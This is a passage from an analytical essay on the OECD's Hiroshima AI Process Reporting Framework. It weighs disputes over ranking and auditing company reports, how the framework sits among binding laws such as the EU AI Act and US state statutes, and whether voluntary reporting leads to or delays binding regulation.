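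A deeper problem with relying on investors is that they mostly care about risks to a company's finances. Saeri and colleagues interpret their data as showing that companies, too, tend to report these risks and leave out those that fall on the public. Pressure from investors might well improve reporting on fraud and lawsuits but produce little on concentration of power.

The analogy holds for flattering disclosure. Research on environmental reporting has found companies that disclose selectively instead of changing what they do, and nothing in HAIP would prevent its participants from doing the same. HAIP may also follow the path of carbon reporting. *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms* reviews earlier work reporting that the public and investors lost trust in voluntary reports, markets marked companies down, and calls for mandates grew. Voluntary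 reporting can therefore lead towards compulsory reporting by failing, as well as by building up good practice.

### The dispute over ranking

In ESG reporting, rating agencies turn long reports into scores that investors can use. Ema and colleagues tried something similar for HAIP reports at their meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, presenting evaluation criteria and a sample ranking. The audience included employees of companies that a ranking would grade, and some participants objected strongly.

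The researchers largely agreed with the objectors. They now describe a HAIP report as a "credit for transparency efforts" and warn auditors, rating agencies and the press against simple scores. Their main argument is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a ranking rewarded detail, companies would write more without necessarily doing more. The researchers add that a fair evaluation has to consider a company's industry and cultural setting, and that companies may stop taking part if they risk a bad grade.

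Bogen and colleagues argue that good practice earns little credit without comparison. Early participants may get some credit just for taking part, but after that the framework's value depends on readers being able to tell the best participants from those with a lot to improve.

The participation objection to ranking is the stronger of the two, because a company at the bottom of a voluntary list can leave it. CDP is also voluntary and scores companies on how credible and comprehensive their disclosures are, yet most of the British companies in the emissions study took part. Goodhart's law is a good reason to avoid a crude overall score, but it applies to nearly every indicator, including emissions, which a company can reduce by outsourcing its most polluting work. The Tokyo recommendations also conflict with each other, since investors are unlikely to reward HAIP reports they cannot compare.

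Bogen and colleagues suggest two options short of a league table. Readers could filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic, so that a hospital choosing a supplier could compare how similar firms handle incidents. Civil society groups could also recognise companies whose reporting and governance meet a sufficient standard.

### Saying what an auditor has checked

Any comparison of reports, ranked or not, depends on the accuracy of the answers in them. The British emissions study could rely on verified data, whereas a HAIP report offers only the organisation's own attestation. Making reporting mandatory would not be enough to ensure reliable answers. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025), which examined EU sustainability reporting before the 2026 cutback, found the quality of the information uncertain and enforcement weak.

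Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations state which parts of their report an independent party has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. The OECD would not have to check anything itself, and a small firm with no audits could still take part by saying so. Ema and colleagues would rather keep external audits in schemes separate from HAIP, but the two positions are compatible, since the report could disclose the results of an audit done elsewhere.

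An auditor still needs criteria to audit against. A statement such as "We conduct red teaming" is easy to confirm but gives a customer very little information. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, offers a firmer basis because it requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it. If HAIP reports linked each control to the risk it addresses, as Saeri and colleagues want, an auditor could check whether the control exists and plausibly deals with that risk. Judging how well the control works would require test results, which the first round of reports rarely included.

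## Where the framework sits among other rules, and whether it leads to binding law

Binding rules now cover much of what the Reporting Framework covers, and some of the companies that file reports with the OECD must also follow those rules.

| Rules | What is binding | On whom | Are company reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting Framework | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, in full |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties, plus safety duties for the riskiest models | Providers of models on the EU market | Mostly no, apart from a summary of training data |
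| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Nothing by itself | Providers that sign | Mostly no |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Duties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify | It creates no company reports |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Planning and oversight tasks, with no direct penalties for companies | Mainly the government | It requires none |
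| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports, and in Illinois outside audits | Large developers of frontier models | Frameworks yes; incident reports go to the state |

The EU has tied a voluntary code to a binding law, the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) took effect on 2 August 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code of Practice as the default way to show compliance with those duties. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that the code sets baseline requirements for every provider and further safety and security requirements for models with "systemic risk". A provider that declines to sign must satisfy the regulator in some other way, whereas a company that ignores the HAIP faces no such requirement under it.

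Japan's AI Promotion Act lets ministries request information from businesses, analyse cases of misuse and issue guidance (Yoshinaga, 2025, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*).

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) for partly overlapping institutions that govern the same subject without an agreed hierarchy. In their case, agreements on trade, patents, farming and biodiversity all applied in some way to seeds and genes. They argued that negotiators always start with existing rules in place, that governments take an issue to whichever forum suits them, and that countries often resolve contradictions between the rules only during implementation. Robert Keohane and Victor later argued, in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), that a loose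 complex can be more flexible and adaptable than one comprehensive treaty.

AI governance has no single authority to resolve conflicts between rules. The OECD cannot overrule the European Commission, and no court reconciles the Hiroshima Code with California's statutes. Huw Roberts and colleagues, quoted in Ullah and Sohail's *Regulating AI Across Borders* (2025), call AI governance a "weak regime complex" because its overlapping initiatives are non-binding and do not align in substance. Scholars disagree about whether the HAIP can help align them.

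### What scholars expect of it

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), who work at Japanese law schools, think the Hiroshima Code of Conduct can lead to binding law. They compared the Code with the main AI policy documents of Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and found them highly interoperable. They expect the Code to work partly as common guidance, which companies follow because it is good governance or because they anticipate regulation. Legislators could also write it into national law by citing it or copying its content.

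Habuka and Socol de la Osa's comparison is less useful for judging interoperability in practice. Several of the documents, such as Canada's code for generative AI and the NIST framework, are also voluntary, and general principles are easy to match. A company needs to know whether its work for one regulator will satisfy another, and it cannot learn that from a shared commitment to transparency. Habuka and Socol de la Osa themselves say that the Code is still too vague to be of much practical use.

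Their remedies would make it much more demanding. The G7 would agree on a glossary, list typical risks, sort systems by their potential for harm, and standardise the format of transparency and incident reports. They also suggest certification for high-risk systems, repeated audits and redress for people whom AI harms, possibly with a shift in the burden of proof. The journal accepted the article in October 2024, before the Reporting Framework opened. Version 2.0 has since introduced a more standard format and a separate role for deployers, both in line with their proposals, but certification and redress remain proposals.

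In *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process*, Ema, Kudo and colleagues (2026) describe the HAIP as a "third way" between the EU's binding law and the United States' market-driven approach. They emphasise stewardship, which roughly means looking after shared rules and bringing participants together without giving orders. They argue that the HAIP gains "input legitimacy" from inclusive participation and "output legitimacy" from effective reporting, and that democracies that are not great powers could adopt the model. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who helped drive the process, is one of the four authors, so the chapter is partly an insider's case for it. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Callegari and Alaamer also use the phrase "third way" and see the HAIP as a way for countries that are still building AI institutions to align with shared principles before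 they regulate.

The model may not work well in other countries. Yoshinaga attributes the success of soft law in Japan to local conditions. Companies there expect to lose public trust or government support if they ignore a guideline, or to face stricter regulation later, and leading companies often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines. Another country that copied the questionnaire might have none of that pressure. It is also hard to claim output legitimacy for the framework while readers can verify so little of the reports.

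Ullah and Sohail reject the soft-law approach altogether. They argue that companies and states can ignore voluntary norms when convenient, and that overlapping schemes let them choose the least demanding one. They want a binding treaty with obligations that vary by a country's capacity, annexes for sensitive uses such as biometric surveillance, and a "Global AI Observatory" to monitor compliance.

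Ullah and Sohail's argument about forum-shopping is weaker than their argument about enforcement. Their example is a company that aligns with the OECD's principles while avoiding the AI Act, but a company that sells a covered system in the EU has to obey the Act whatever else it has signed. The treaties they prefer as models are also softer than the word "binding" suggests. Countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, and Ullah and Sohail acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention has no strong enforcement body and depends on peer pressure and voluntary compliance. A treaty like these would bind states to take part, which the HAIP cannot do, but it might not check companies' conduct any better.

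### Who sets the terms

Ullah and Sohail also object to the G7 and the OECD as "exclusive clubs", because countries outside them, especially poorer ones, must live under rules that others wrote. Callegari and Alaamer, who view the HAIP much more favorably, also worry that governance models from elsewhere will shape AI in the Global South. China is the largest absentee, and in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*, a speaker named Taira supports the HAIP but insists that international governance must include China.

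The G7 involves other countries through the Friends Group, which had 58 members by October 2025, according to Yoshinaga. But joining the group does not give a country a vote on the Code. Under version 1 of the reporting framework, organisations in 13 of the group's countries were also ineligible to file a report, though their governments had endorsed the process. Bogen and colleagues recommended extending eligibility to more of these countries.

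It is unclear whether the country restriction still applies. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the page that introduces version 2.0, invites developers, deployers and providers across the AI value chain and mentions no limit by country. The OECD may have dropped the rule, or it may have left it off a page meant to attract participants. A published report from one of the 13 countries would show that the rule had been dropped. Wider eligibility would answer only part of the objection, since the G7 would still control the Code on which the questions are based.

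### Statutes that copy or cite the framework

The framework could lead to binding law most directly if a legislature borrowed from the Code or the questionnaire. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, describes soft law as a "living laboratory" where governments can try out ideas such as risk assessments before they codify them. His main example is the AI Act, whose requirements he traces to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, four years before the Hiroshima summit. The example therefore supports his general point but doesn't show that the HAIP in particular leads to binding law.

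Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw opportunities for the Code to shape domestic rules in every G7 jurisdiction, but several have since disappeared. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought could turn the Code's principles into enforceable rules, died when Parliament was prorogued. In the United States, the Trump administration revoked the executive order that Habuka and Socol de la Osa had expected to produce guidance for each sector. The EU did produce its Code of Practice, another opportunity they had identified, but similar content alone would not show that its drafters drew on the Hiroshima process.

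Japan has come closest to bringing the framework into binding law. The government included the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI in its 2024 AI Guidelines for Business, and Ema and colleagues write of the HAIP's "integration into" the AI Promotion Act. The Act directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, which could include the HAIP's. But the business guidelines are voluntary and the Act has no direct penalties, so neither penalizes a company for disregarding the Hiroshima Code. A much stronger proposal from the governing party in February 2024 would have required developers of powerful models to take seven measures, including third-party vulnerability checks.

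### Reports as evidence of compliance

A regulator could also accept a HAIP report as partial proof that a company has followed the law. Some of the companies Ema and colleagues interviewed in 2025 hoped for something like this, because it would spare them from reporting the same information several times.

The best evidence on the potential overlap comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French organisation that compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the Code of Practice in June 2026. According to OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post on its policy blog, 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". "These" refers to the 80%, so the share of all questions with strong or partial alignment is 0.58 × 0.80, or about 46%. In a questionnaire of 100 questions, that would mean:

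- 46 questions that align strongly or partly with EU requirements;
- 34 that touch on EU requirements but align less closely;
- 20 that fall outside the EU rules.

The overlap is real, but treating 58% as the share of the whole questionnaire overstates it. The post also counts strong and partial alignment together, so a company may be able to reuse its EU material almost unchanged for far fewer than 46% of the questions.

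CeSIA counted HAIP questions, so the figures don't measure how much of EU law a HAIP report would cover. A short questionnaire could match the AI Act on every point it raises and still omit most of what the Act requires. The post describes only how a company can reuse evidence prepared for the EU in a HAIP report. Reusing a HAIP report for the EU would be much harder, because a regulator needs more than a general public statement that a company tests its models.

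No regulator is known to accept a HAIP report as proof of compliance. In November 2025, Arisa Ema told companies that reporting does not directly constitute compliance with Japan's AI Promotion Act. Reporting can still help them work out what they may have to disclose, according to *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, Tokyo College's report of the event. An NEC representative said at the same event that the company had joined partly because it thought HAIP discussions were likely to align with future Japanese policy. Preparing for possible rules gives a company a reason to report even if those rules are never adopted.

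### Conditions in public contracts

A government can make a voluntary text binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. Faveri and colleagues call this the "power of the purse", in contrast to the "power of the pen", or legislation. This approach needs no new law and affects only companies that want government contracts.

In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI. Yoshinaga writes that it applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business throughout procurement and contracting. Those guidelines include the Hiroshima principles, so some of the HAIP's content now reaches companies that sell AI to Japanese ministries. The conditions cover how suppliers behave, and suppliers can meet them without filing a HAIP report. No government is known to require a report from bidders, although Bogen and colleagues have suggested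 giving bidders credit for good ones.

### Liability for false statements

A company may be free not to report, but it is not necessarily free to lie in a report. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, a presentation to a meeting of government AI safety institutes, proposed three levels of protection:

| Level | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
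| Expert support | Advisers help companies write accurate reports, before and after filing | AI safety institutes, the OECD, the UN |
| Oversight | Authorities prohibit unfair or deceptive practices | Government agencies and courts |
| Social accountability | Outsiders detect and deter false claims | Civil society, markets, journalists, academics |

The middle level could carry penalties without any change to the HAIP, because many countries already prohibit deceptive commercial statements. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the same words the presentation uses. In 2024, the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". If a developer falsely told the OECD that outside experts test every model before release, a regulator might treat that statement as deceptive too.

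To win a case over a false statement in a HAIP report, the FTC would generally have to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and few consumers read these reports. A business customer that relied on a report when choosing a supplier might have a better claim. Vague answers are a bigger obstacle, because nobody can easily prove that a company's safeguards were not "appropriate". Liability for false statements could even make reports vaguer, since a precise answer carries more legal risk than a general one. Expert support might counter this a little if it taught companies how to be specific safely.

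The Tokyo researchers cite no case of an authority taking action over a HAIP report, and none is publicly known. Still, this is the only one of the four routes that could already apply to every report in the archive, depending on the law where the company does business.

### Whether voluntary reporting delays law

Ullah and Sohail argue that soft law hinders binding law. States that rely on voluntary codes resist binding commitments, they write, and powerful companies cite the flexibility of soft law to avoid stricter duties. The HAIP offers some support for this argument. Some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed reported partly in the hope of influencing regulation, and the industry group Business at OECD calls the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. A government under pressure to regulate can cite the reports as a sign that companies are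 already open.

Japan moved from a 2024 proposal with seven required measures to a 2025 act without penalties, which is consistent with this argument but only weak evidence that the HAIP caused the change. Japanese ministries had preferred soft law for AI since well before the Hiroshima summit, and the government also wanted to make the country an easy place to develop AI.

Voluntary reporting has not prevented legislation in the EU or in American states. The EU helped write the Hiroshima Code while it was negotiating the AI Act, and then adopted the Act. American states passed frontier AI laws after OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had started filing reports. Pasqua notes that a federal executive order of 11 December 2025 seeks to limit the states' authority to regulate AI. That order is a larger obstacle to state laws than voluntary reporting is. If it succeeds, voluntary schemes will make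 up a larger share of the remaining AI governance in the United States.

Yoshinaga's account suggests a different reason to keep legislation possible, which is that it adds to the pressure on companies. In Yoshinaga's view, the Japanese government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails. If companies came to believe that reporting had permanently replaced legislation, they would lose one of their main reasons to report carefully.

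### The American state laws

State laws in California and New York appear to make compulsory what the Hiroshima Code of Conduct asked of developers in 2023, which included disclosing their risk management policies and sharing information about incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027 of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and will give them 72 hours to report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

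But these laws have a well-documented American history. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, more than four months before the OECD launched the Reporting Framework. He also convened experts whose recommendations on transparency shaped SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the RAISE Act built on California's law. Illinois passed a similar statute in July 2026 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. HAIP has never required participants to get an audit, so Illinois can hardly have taken that idea from the framework.

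The similarities probably come from shared sources. Leading American developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting when the G7 issued its Code in October 2023. Pasqua believes that soft law often turns into hard law, but he groups SB 53 with American rules that reflect national priorities and may not match international frameworks, rather than citing it as an example of that change.

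On this evidence, the state laws arose independently of the HAIP. However, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its safety framework, and a developer could cite the Hiroshima Code there. The citation would then be part of a document the developer is legally required to publish, although the law does not require it to cite the Code.
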